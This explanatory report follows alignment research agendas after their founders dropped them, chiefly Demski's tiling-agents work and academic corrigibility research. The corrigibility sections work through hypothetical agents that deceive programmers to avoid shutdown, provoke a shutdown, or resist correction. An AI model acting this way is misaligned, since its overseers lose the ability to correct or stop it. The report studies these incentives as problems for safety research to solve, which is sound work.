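# Who takes up alignment research agendas after their founding organization leaves them

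## What counts as an orphaned agenda, and what counts as adopting it

At the end of June 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, parted with its whole Agent Foundations team. The team did mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals, trust and self-modification are. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the decision on 14 June. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI leaders who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to yield much in the time they thought was left. MIRI wrote that the researchers would continue independently. Nobody had solved the problems the team was working on or shown them to be misconceived. Other organizations, including OpenAI, have closed or lost research programs in the same field, and it is seldom obvious who, if anyone, continues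 the work.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that look good, and a system can learn to produce such outputs by means its developers would reject. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, describes the danger as models that try to manipulate and deceive people, and aims to train models that are helpful and honest instead. The field's branches include interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally; scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly; and agent foundations, the most abstract branch.

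AI companies pay for much of the time spent on technical AI safety research. In its 2025 review of the field, Arb Research put the work of adjusting existing models' outputs at more than 500 full-time equivalents, most of them at the large developers. Researchers outside the companies depend on governments and philanthropists. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had £27 million for its first round, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI received more than 800 applications and chose 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. Philanthropists sometimes give far more to one recipient. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $160 million to a single new nonprofit.

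Four kinds of adopter are common. An independent researcher works on grants or donations, with no employer to set the topic, and can keep an agenda unchanged while the money lasts. A university group has students and long time horizons, and needs publishable results. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI) has computing power and access to models that outsiders lack. A fellowship program pays newcomers to do research under a mentor for a few months. MATS, for example, offers places with Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI's Agent Foundations team, and other places in ARC's offices. Sometimes the old team instead takes the work to a new employer.

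### The parts of an agenda

An agenda is a research program with a problem, a theory of how solving it helps, methods, and people who know the work. The program that UK AISI's Alignment Team published in May 2025 has all four. Its problem is AI systems that act outside human control in ways that could cause egregious harm. Its theory is that many routes to such harm depend on deception, so making a system honest would block them. People could also ask an honest system whether a proposed plan was dangerous.

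The methods come from theoretical computer science. In debate, developers train a system on a game whose winning strategy is supposed to be giving honest and accurate answers. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training process will meet a specification if it gets enough data, training time and network capacity. The people were the team and the outside specialists it hoped to fund.

An agenda's problem, theory and method separate easily. In earlier versions of debate, a dishonest player can quickly construct an argument that an honest player would need exponentially long to refute. This result, called the obfuscated arguments problem, weakened the method but not the agenda's underlying problem or theory, so the team began working on a repaired protocol. A complexity theorist can also spend years on obfuscated arguments without holding any view about AI risk. UK AISI was counting on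 this when it planned to turn the gaps in alignment proposals into self-contained questions and to pay specialists who were not yet working on alignment.

People belong on the list because papers leave out a good deal, including the judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. The nonprofit Resolution describes this judgment as tacit knowledge that researchers acquire through long experience and intensive mentorship, so an adopter who has only the papers starts without it.

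### When an agenda is orphaned

An agenda becomes orphaned when its founding organization stops staffing or funding it. Showing that anyone solved or refuted the agenda requires separate evidence, such as a proof, a working method or a counterexample.

An owner's loss of hope in an agenda is poor evidence that the agenda has been refuted. In December 2020 Soares wrote that an engineering-heavy research push, which MIRI had begun in 2017, had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI still gave the program some support in 2021 and 2022, so it was not yet orphaned. The 2024 verdict on Agent Foundations concerned the time available. Replying to readers under the newsletter, a member of MIRI's staff said it was net-positive that the work existed, but that the leadership lacked the hope to keep funding it. OpenAI's Superalignment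 team, which studied how to steer and control AI much smarter than people, lasted about one year of the four it had given itself to solve the problem.

An organization can also demote an agenda without dropping it. Agent Foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013 until engineering work replaced it in 2017. In 2021 and 2022 the Agent Foundations team stayed the same size and MIRI made no effort to enlarge it, but MIRI didn't stop staffing the work until June 2024. More recently, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up the ambition of fully reverse-engineering networks in favor of work that it can test on today's models. The same team still does interpretability at the company, but anyone outside who continues the ambitious version is working on something DeepMind has demoted.

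Changes of name cause the opposite mistake, making work that continued look as if it ended. Apollo Research (2024) reported that it was working on "Sparse Parameter Decomposition", a way of splitting a neural network's parameters into simple components. The methods that followed were Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition. The first and last names share the initials SPD, and a search for the original name would suggest that the work had stopped within months.

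Four departures since 2024 have fully or partly met the definition of orphaning. The table also includes ARC's change of approach, which resembles them, for comparison.

| Organization | Agenda | Date | What the organization did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superalignment | Public by 17 May 2024; under way for some weeks before | Moved the remaining members into other research teams; set up a Safety and Security Committee |
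| MIRI | Agent Foundations | End of June 2024 | Put policy and public communications first |
| ARC | Most approaches in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge | By 23 October 2024 | Kept the goal and sought it through mechanistic explanations of neural networks |
| Apollo Research | Parameter decomposition | Between December 2024 and May 2026 | Turned to the science of scheming, monitoring of AI agents, and governance |
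| UK AISI | Scalable oversight with asymptotic guarantees | 2026, part of the team | Kept a red-teaming group; expected to run further academic grants |

MIRI's date is the most certain. Abram Demski wrote on 8 August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, which is consistent with that date. OpenAI's date is less certain because the company described a gradual change. It said it had begun integrating the team's work into its research teams "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported on 28 May that the team had been dissolved less than ten days earlier, which is slightly too late.

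The index in LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center* dates ARC's original report to 14 December 2021 and the overview announcing the change to 23 October 2024. Apollo's own updates give only a range of dates. It was developing parameter decomposition in December 2024, while Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability.

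OpenAI's case is also the least clear of the four on the facts. If the same people continued the same work in other teams, the agenda lost little more than its name. But its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and a year and a half later Arb Research's review found several safety teams at OpenAI, no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda. The staff may have kept some methods, but the program as a whole, with its own leaders and deadline, no longer existed.

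### Tests for adoption

An adopter is a person or body that puts sustained working time into all or part of an orphaned agenda. Classifying a case requires knowing who spends the time, on which part, and for what stated reason.

Someone continues an agenda if they work on the original problem for the original reason, even if their methods are completely different. For example, a mathematician who uses new tools to study MIRI's questions about self-modification continues the agenda if their reason is that unsafe self-modifying AI would be a catastrophe. The test is whether the adopter's own statement of purpose describes the same problem and the same benefit as the founder's.

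Extraction takes a method, a dataset or a question from an agenda and drops the rest. An adopter's project counts as extraction if it would still make sense to someone who rejected the founder's theory of how the work helps. Resolution expects to do some extraction itself, since it wants to apply deep ideas from agent foundations "more prosaically", on top of existing language-model techniques. Extraction can be valuable, and it may well do more for the safety of current systems than the original program did, but it leaves no one working on the original problem.

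Relocation means that the same people carry the same agenda to another employer. Both the people and the work have to match, since researchers often change subject when they change jobs. Parameter decomposition meets both conditions. Lee Sharkey's Alignment Forum profile lists Goodfire, an interpretability company, as Sharkey's employer and Apollo as an organization Sharkey cofounded. MATS's *Lee Sharkey* names two parameter decomposition methods as the focus of the team at Goodfire.

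Stated reasons are easy to give, and a grant applicant will lean toward those the funder wants to hear. Working time is better evidence, but organizations rarely publish it, so it has to be estimated from staff pages, author lists, job advertisements and grant records. Surveys are of limited help. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its review and acknowledges that the review mostly captures legible work on legible problems, meaning problems where an outsider can recognize progress, for example by a score or a theorem. An adopter who spends two years thinking and publishes nothing may not appear, so absence from the review is weak evidence that an agenda has no adopter.

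Citing an agenda doesn't count as adopting it, because a citation doesn't require any time spent working on the agenda. Anthropic's researchers, writing about automating alignment work, cite ARC's 2021 report as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, to explain why they chose something easier to measure. A citation count would include this as uptake. UK AISI's agenda likewise lists two of ARC's open problems among those it would like to see solved, which invites others to work on them.

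Shared keywords mislead in the same way. Arb Research's review mentions a Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, but the name alone is not evidence that the laboratory took over anything from OpenAI. Resolution lists agent foundations among the areas it is excited about, but it plans to cover only some of them at first, so the listing is only an intention until Resolution assigns someone to the subject.

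### Four hard cases

MIRI's dismissal of its team clearly orphaned the team's agenda, but it is harder to say whether the agenda was adopted. The leadership considered keeping the researchers as an independent group under its legal umbrella, with restricted funding, and decided against it, so staffing and funding both ended. The members planned to go on with the same work for the same reasons. With no new employer, this would be continuation by independent researchers rather than relocation, but a plan doesn't count until they spend working time on it. Demski had no funding in August 2024 and had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision process and then on grant and job applications. Demski was also getting back to research without pay, which counts as continuation if it lasts.

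Eliciting latent knowledge is not an orphaned agenda, because ARC never left the problem, which is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes instead of what it predicts a human would think. In its overview, ARC said it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report, but it kept the goal. A copy of ARC's homepage at Longterm Wiki still refers readers to that report for the broader agenda, and Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) announces his return to lead ARC toward detecting and correcting misalignment through mechanistic explanations. The discarded approaches do count as orphaned parts of the agenda, and others can adopt them.

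ARC also hands out pieces of its current work. In a 2026 account of ARC's research, one of its researchers describes some problems as well suited to "parcelling out to academics", such as extending a result to transformers or to Turing machines. Those academics are contributing to an agenda that ARC is still pursuing, so counting them as adopters of an orphaned agenda would inflate the total.

UK AISI lost part of its Alignment Team, but nobody at the institute had decided to end the agenda. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving gives family reasons for moving to California, promises to stay on as an adviser and invites experienced researchers to apply for the vacant job. Other members of the team joined Irving in founding Resolution, which again aims at asymptotic guarantees and scalable oversight, so for these people and methods the agenda has relocated.

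Whether anything was orphaned depends on what work UK AISI still staffs. Its *The Alignment Project* continues to offer grantees the support of an Alignment team, and MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* describes a sub-team that stress-tests models, which is different work. The fund has slowed. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* once gave summer 2026 as its reopening date, but the institute now considers a similar program in 2026 unlikely. The fairest description is that the work split, with the theory moving to Resolution and the grant-making staying with the government. If UK AISI hires new theorists for the old program, two organizations will be running it, and neither will count as having adopted an orphaned agenda.

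In a 2015 paper, MIRI researchers helped pose the problem of corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, were analyzing a version of the problem by the following year, long before MIRI dismissed its team, so MIRI's departure cannot have caused that work. Groups that continue work on a problem after its founding organization leaves are very important to progress on it, but a measure of who responds to the departure should count only the working time people added afterward.

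## Independent researchers on small grants

Abram Demski worked on MIRI's Agent Foundations team from 2017 until MIRI dismissed the team, and has since used private donations to continue part of its research. Public records of Demski's budget, income and results make this the best-documented case of one person continuing an agenda after its founding organization left it.

### Why MIRI let the team go

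The dismissal followed a change of strategy in 2023. MIRI decided to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI and to support that aim with public communication. Research became a lower priority than either. MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. In a poll that fall, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

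Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in the same strategy update. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage beyond the short term, and wanted the organization to use its Agent Foundations experience to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

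MIRI's leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group (fiscal sponsorship), as MIRI already did for the research group AI Impacts. The newsletter doesn't include the leadership's reasons for rejecting either option.

One reader asked why an organization campaigning for a pause wouldn't sponsor the research that a pause is meant to make time for. MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that the organization was still open to other alignment projects, including ones that would be useful only after a pause. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the dismissal but changed sides after talking with the team, reasoning that a separate group could raise its own money and choose its own questions without depending on an employer that had lost faith in the work. This reader spent several weeks helping the researchers look for a sponsor, but the researchers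 hadn't yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda.

### Where the researchers went

MIRI's announcement named only one team member, Scott Garrabrant, who planned to continue independently. Sam Eisenstat, another of Demski's former colleagues, developed a mathematical theory of how concepts form. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduces it as an account of how a reasoner should posit latent variables, the hidden quantities that explain what it observes. Demski hopes to use the theory to develop definitions of agency and corrigibility that still work when an AI system's concepts change.

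Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor of one of MIRI's best-known papers, has left alignment theory. His profile reads "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement". According to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he spent seven years at MIRI before cofounding the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human germline engineering. He is still motivated by the danger from AI, and his new work fits Soares and Yudkowsky's preference for making people smarter first. But it doesn't continue Agent Foundations, because he no longer works on that agenda's problems.

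Demski centered his own program on the tiling agents problem. In a funding request written for December 2024, he said he knew of nobody else continuing this research, apart from students he was about to take on. The request was later posted on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects.

### The tiling agents problem

Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own code. The version that makes the change is the predecessor, and the version that results is the successor. The predecessor has a property that its developers care about, such as refusing actions that could cause catastrophic harm. The tiling agents problem is to determine when the predecessor will choose to keep that property in the successor.

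*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions of an agent trust later versions in this sense, for every change under consideration that could remove the properties. The name refers to tiles that repeat across a plane.

A safeguard rarely tiles on its own, because the rest of the agent determines whether the agent has a reason to remove it. The theory therefore studies whole decision procedures. A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows how a procedure can fail. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

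Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a disposition to refuse is worth nothing. After the coin lands heads, though, an agent that considers only its present situation sees a $10 loss and refuses. If this agent could edit itself before the toss, it would replace its decision procedure with one that makes it pay, so the original procedure doesn't tile.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. It pays the $10, so it has nothing to gain by binding itself in advance.

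One version of UDT chooses a whole policy at once, specifying what to do in every situation. It tiles almost trivially. For any policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without one. If the world rewards only outward behavior, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has already worked out everything it will ever do, so it has no real successor to trust.

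### Trust without prediction

A realistic agent has to do new thinking in new situations. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed the Vingean Principle, which requires a tiling result to allow for a predecessor that can't predict its successor's actions. Similarly, people already trust a strong chess program to win without knowing which moves it will make.

The early research tried to establish this kind of trust by formal proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent could trust its successors if it could prove that their conclusions would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this when the successor uses the same axioms, because a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The predecessor would have to check the successor's conclusions one by one or accept only successors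 with weaker axioms, so each generation would lose reasoning power. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't obstruct agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski's recent work builds on this.

Probabilities cause a different problem for an agent that applies UDT to one decision at a time. The agent must press a red or green button on two occasions, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first press before the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent believes there is a 20 percent chance that it presses green on the other occasion, whatever it does now, then pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red.

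Suppose that on the first occasion the agent can also choose to press green and rewire itself to press green on the second. This option is worth $10, so the agent takes it. It modifies itself because it doesn't trust its later self to coordinate. If it had put the chance of green on the other occasion above one third, it would have pressed green without rewiring itself.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof compares forcing a later choice with leaving it free. Forcing the choice can't be worth more than the best available combination of a present choice and a later one. If the predecessor knows that its successor will follow a rule that selects the later choice in that combination, leaving the successor free is worth at least as much as forcing it. The predecessor needs to know the rule, but not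 which action the rule will select.

The assumptions are strong. One excludes coordination failures like the one with the buttons, and another limits each self-modification to a single later choice. The most demanding requires the agent to estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean Principle.

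### Where logical induction comes in

Relaxing that assumption requires a theory of agents that haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know. A person can be unsure whether a large number is prime and settle the question by calculating, without observing anything new. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt. Its usual justification is that a reasoner with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker can take money from any limited reasoner just by calculating further, so requiring reasoners to avoid all such bets is too strict.

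Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, sets a more attainable standard. Roughly, no betting strategy that a computer can run efficiently should be able to make unlimited profits from the reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that meets this standard can form sensible expectations about its own later reasoning, which is what a predecessor needs to trust a successor it can't predict.

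Combining logical induction with UDT has proved difficult. UDT evaluates actions using the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any moment, and a statement describing all its beliefs would be longer than any of them. Eisenstat devised a modification that addresses this second problem. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues had only conjectures about the full combination, and they expected even the resulting theorems to be "woefully unrealistic".

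### The economics of one researcher

Demski's budget for 2025 was $144,000. He believed he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere, and he asked for 60 percent of that rate, or $124,800 for a full-time year. Health insurance for himself and a dependent added $19,200. He used half of his bedroom as an office and thought he could live on $100,000 with some compromises.

Around the time he lost his job, Demski applied to two funds that support work on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him a $10,000 speculation grant, an advance it can pay before deciding on an application, and then declined his application. The Long-Term Future Fund still hadn't given him a definite answer when he wrote the Manifund request several months later. Supporters on Patreon, a site for recurring donations, were giving about $2,000 a month. At the rate Demski requested, the speculation grant paid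 for about 25 days of work, and a year of Patreon income would pay for two months.

Most of the money Demski needed came from a private donor who offered $100,000, so he didn't post the request in December 2024 as he had planned. Working out how to transfer the money took about six months, mainly because of taxes, and involved paying lawyers. They settled on sending it through Manifund. The donation covered a little over eight months at the requested rate, or a year at the lower one. By January 2026, according to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), grants and donations had paid for both 2025 and 2026, and he was raising money for 2027.

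Legal and tax advice for a $100,000 grant may cost nearly as much as for a $1 million grant, and a lone researcher has no administrator to deal with it. Donors also can't be sure how much of a researcher's time will go to one agenda. Demski gave a 75 percent probability that he would spend at least 60 percent of a funded year on tiling, and expected to spend some of the rest applying its ideas to language models.

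Private donors can support work that a committee might reject, but their support depends on whom they know and on their own finances. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) describes a $100,000 gift to Sahil, a theorist working on an approach called live theory. The donor had found their conversations extremely productive but was unsure whether Sahil's plans would succeed. The donor gave more than ten times as much that year as in any previous year because they had cashed out some OpenAI equity, a kind of sale that few donors can repeat every year.

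A similar sum can achieve much more when it starts an organization. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that four people gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that grew, merged with Resolution and shared in the $160 million grant. Demski's whole budget was $1,000 more. Manifund chose Timaeus to illustrate its successes, so most small grants surely do worse. Still, an organization can hire people and use early results to raise more money, while Demski's grant paid for one person's time and then had to be replaced.

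### What the work has produced

When Demski wrote *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, before the recent papers, he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT and regarded its stability under self-modification as a conjecture. One reader argued that the conjecture was probably false. *Understanding Trust* gave the first published theorems, but its assumptions are strong enough that the conjecture could still fail in realistic cases. Two of Demski's students became coauthors.

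Demski followed it with *Communication & Trust*, written for the 2025 edition of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment research. The earlier paper treated self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects were known and certain. In the new paper, any action might disrupt the agent's later reasoning, and the agent has to estimate the chance. This is more realistic, since a real system could damage itself by accident. Demski called the new paper an incremental improvement in his *Understanding Trust project update*.

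When he wrote *Coherent Care* (2026), he was preparing a further theorem and having trouble narrowing many ideas down to an achievable step. Much of the essay defends UDT to friends who doubt it, but it also describes a drawback, which is that UDT needs a starting set of beliefs and doesn't specify which one to use. This gap matters most for trust between people and AI systems, which may not divide the world into the same concepts.

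Somebody else has now extended the theorem. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated working paper, relaxes the most demanding of the five assumptions. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by a small amount, and shows that self-modification can then look better than it should by at most that amount. The errors don't multiply along the chain of reasoning, and the agent's average error tends toward zero as it learns.

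The paper still needs a condition on how the agent's beliefs about its different choices relate to one another, unless the agent accepts a less than optimal policy or deliberately explores its environment. The paper doesn't name an author, so it is hard to tell how much working time went into it or whether it came from someone in Demski's circle. Demski's statement about being alone may or may not have been accurate when he made it, but given this paper, it is no longer a safe description of the field.

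### What one person can keep, and what is missing

Working independently has let Demski continue to study the whole problem. The Manifund request lists four uses for tiling results. They could show when AI systems will preserve their own safety properties, when people can justifiably trust AI, and when an AI system will leave people free to correct it. They also serve as a test of decision theories in general. Demski can move among these uses and follow a line of thought for years, as long as donors are patient.

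He has collaborators, including former students and people who come to his open weekly meetings, but no permanent team to continue the work if he stopped. His lack of computing power did little harm while the work needed only pen and paper, but it may matter more now that he relies on AI models to develop proofs.

Finding a successor is harder because much of the knowledge has not been written down. In his request, Demski mentioned many unpublished results and ideas. He recorded most of his project meetings in spring 2025 to explain the agenda to others, but he dislikes listening to himself and found the editing difficult. By January 2026 he had posted two of the videos online.

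A former head of MIRI's communications team left the organization in early 2026 and began studying John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions full time as an independent researcher. Natural abstractions are concepts that many different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth gave the researcher about a week of material to study. Wentworth had never properly written down much of what he knew, and the researcher expected to spend part of the year writing it up for him while waiting to hear from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

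Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda depends less on a single institution than Agent Foundations did. Its goal is a mathematical theory of learning agents in which researchers could state and prove safety guarantees. One of its main tools is infra-Bayesianism. When an agent can't justify choosing one probability distribution, infra-Bayesianism lets it reason with a set of them and plan for the worst. This suits an agent too small to hold an exact model of the world around it. Demski thinks infra-Bayesianism could also help with tiling, by showing how an agent that avoids optimizing too hard could preserve that restraint.

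ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported progress on infra-Bayesian research but said the work wasn't part of the organization and that it was separating the two more fully. It hoped that ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, would support the wider field. Kosoy, not ALTER, founded the agenda, so it still has its founder after the separation. Kosoy can take the work to another host or continue without one. If Kosoy stopped, though, students and collaborators would have to decide whether enough of the agenda was written down for them to continue.

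### Whether persistence amounts to progress

A skeptic can accept that Demski has kept the agenda alive and still think MIRI was right to stop funding it. Demski himself says that progress has been slow and is likely to stay slow, and that such abstract research often takes decades to reach concrete applications. MIRI's researchers expected artificial general intelligence about nine years after 2023. On those figures, even a correct theory would arrive too late.

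The published work answers only part of this objection. Since 2024, researchers have proved tiling theorems for UDT, and later papers have begun to remove the theorems' least realistic assumptions, so the research has progressed. But none of the theorems yet gives an AI developer advice that wasn't already obvious, and Demski himself said tiling results still had a long way to go before they could.

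His best reply is that AI may speed up the research. In 2024, when the case for this was mostly speculative, the reader who helped the team look for a sponsor similarly argued that this kind of theory should be ready for a period when AI systems can speed up research.

*What Comes With Cheap Math* (2026) describes an early attempt. Over two months, Demski and Anson Berns used AI models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, to study trust between logical inductors. They asked when an inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress can justifiably defer to one representing an improving AI system. Berns looked mainly for negative results and Demski for positive ones. They had Claude check the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

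Demski felt that the model had passed "some sort of tipping point" because he could now keep making progress, though he wasn't confident that this was faster than working alone. Several times, he found large gaps between the AI's explanations and what Lean had verified. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real people and AI systems. Demski was spending weeks rewriting the results by hand to judge that himself.

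This makes a fairly good case for paying someone to stay with a neglected theory. If proofs become easy to produce, the scarce skill is knowing which theorem would matter, and Demski has been practicing that for more than a decade. The case for paying for the theorems themselves is weaker, since AI may soon reproduce in days what took a year by hand. The new project also simplifies the problem considerably. Its agents don't use updateless reasoning, so they would fail puzzles like counterfactual mugging, and it leaves out self-fulfilling predictions. Demski has published the notes and AI transcripts with a list of these gaps, and invited others to work on them.

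## University groups and the need for a publishable question

Demski can spend years on the tiling problem without a finished result, as long as his donors agree, but a doctoral student has to persuade a supervisor, then conference reviewers, then examiners. All of them will ask what the work adds to earlier papers. University groups therefore take up an agenda only after somebody has turned part of it into a question that these people accept.

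Reviewers have to recognize the question, which usually means it uses a formalism or benchmark from their field and has a literature to cite. A student has to be able to answer it before the doctorate ends. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a publishable result in biology or astrophysics can take a whole six-year doctorate, while AI experiments are quick and competition is fierce. The group also has to be able to afford the computing. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips. Adam Gleave, founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science isn't structured to support work on that scale.

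Universities offer intellectual freedom, but on a stipend of roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Some academics leave despite that freedom, including the mathematician Daniel Murfet, who gave up tenure.

Researchers usually adapt an agenda for a university by taking its smallest hard case, stating it in the terms of an established discipline, and proving or measuring something about it. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding which statements a model represents as true, suits this approach, as do theorems on weak-to-strong generalization, in which weaker supervisors train stronger models. Researchers have been restating corrigibility in this way longer than any other topic.

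### Corrigibility as MIRI posed it

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for a corrigible AI system, meaning one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

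Most of the paper studies only a shutdown button. The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have two utility functions. U_N is a first and possibly flawed attempt to state their goals, and U_S rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

This fails unless the reward for shutting down is exactly right. Suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 10, and the chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 50 percent. Deceiving the programmers cuts that chance to 10 percent but reduces the value of the agent's work to 9. If shutting down is worth 0, not interfering with the button has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and deception has one of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives.

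Raising the reward to 20 creates the opposite problem. The agent might now give up 1 to provoke the programmers, making a press 90 percent likely. This is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, while leaving the button alone is worth 15. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. In this example, a reward of 10 removes both incentives by making the agent indifferent to the button, but the agent then has no reason to repair a broken button either.

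*Corrigibility* presents a small formal model as a starting point for understanding corrigibility, without expecting real systems to have literal buttons attached. MIRI itself therefore isolated the part of the problem that academics later found easiest to use. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced that a workshop at AAAI-2015, an AI conference, had accepted the paper, which described even this simple problem as "wide-open".

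### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley changed the model so that pressing the off switch gives the agent information. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot tries to maximize a human's utility but doesn't know what a proposed action is worth to her. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

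The action has an unknown value U. Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. If the human is rational, she allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. For example, if U is equally likely to be 10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot gains 3 by letting her control the switch.

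Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse when the human is rational, and is strictly better when the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Waiting becomes less valuable as the human makes more mistakes. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 in the example, and the robot would act without asking. They accept this consequence because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

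The off-switch game gave computer scientists a standard model, a quantity to calculate and assumptions to relax. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings that MIRI supported. It covers every distribution of the robot's beliefs and the human's errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Its acknowledgments also mention a grant from the Australian Research Council.

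The game keeps MIRI's concern that an AI system could prevent people from switching it off, but leaves out repair and the creation of successors. Its human judges the action's value correctly apart from random errors, so the robot cannot deceive her. The game also relies on uncertainty about utility, which MIRI had already judged insufficient. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent told to maximize people's internal satisfaction. The agent might be unsure which drug satisfies people most and would learn this from them, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

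*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) turned this objection into examples within the Berkeley group's own framework. If programmers make a mistake in the set of reward functions the robot considers possible, a shutdown command may no longer carry the information that gives the robot a reason to obey. Carey therefore argued for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module.

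The same line of work was still producing papers in 2026, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, which analyzes a robot that infers a person's goal from a single action. If the best action for the true goal is also a best action for another goal, the robot can't be certain which goal the person has, even when the person chooses perfectly.

### Shutdown through incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, brought the problem to philosophers. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he presents it as an example of "constructive decision theory", the study of how people want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. In his version, the task is to design agents that shut down when somebody presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue goals competently.

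Thornley proves three theorems, which apply to a wider class of agents than MIRI's. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Patient agents will also accept losses early to influence the button later. Any solution has to violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so Thornley uses the conditions to guide the search for one.

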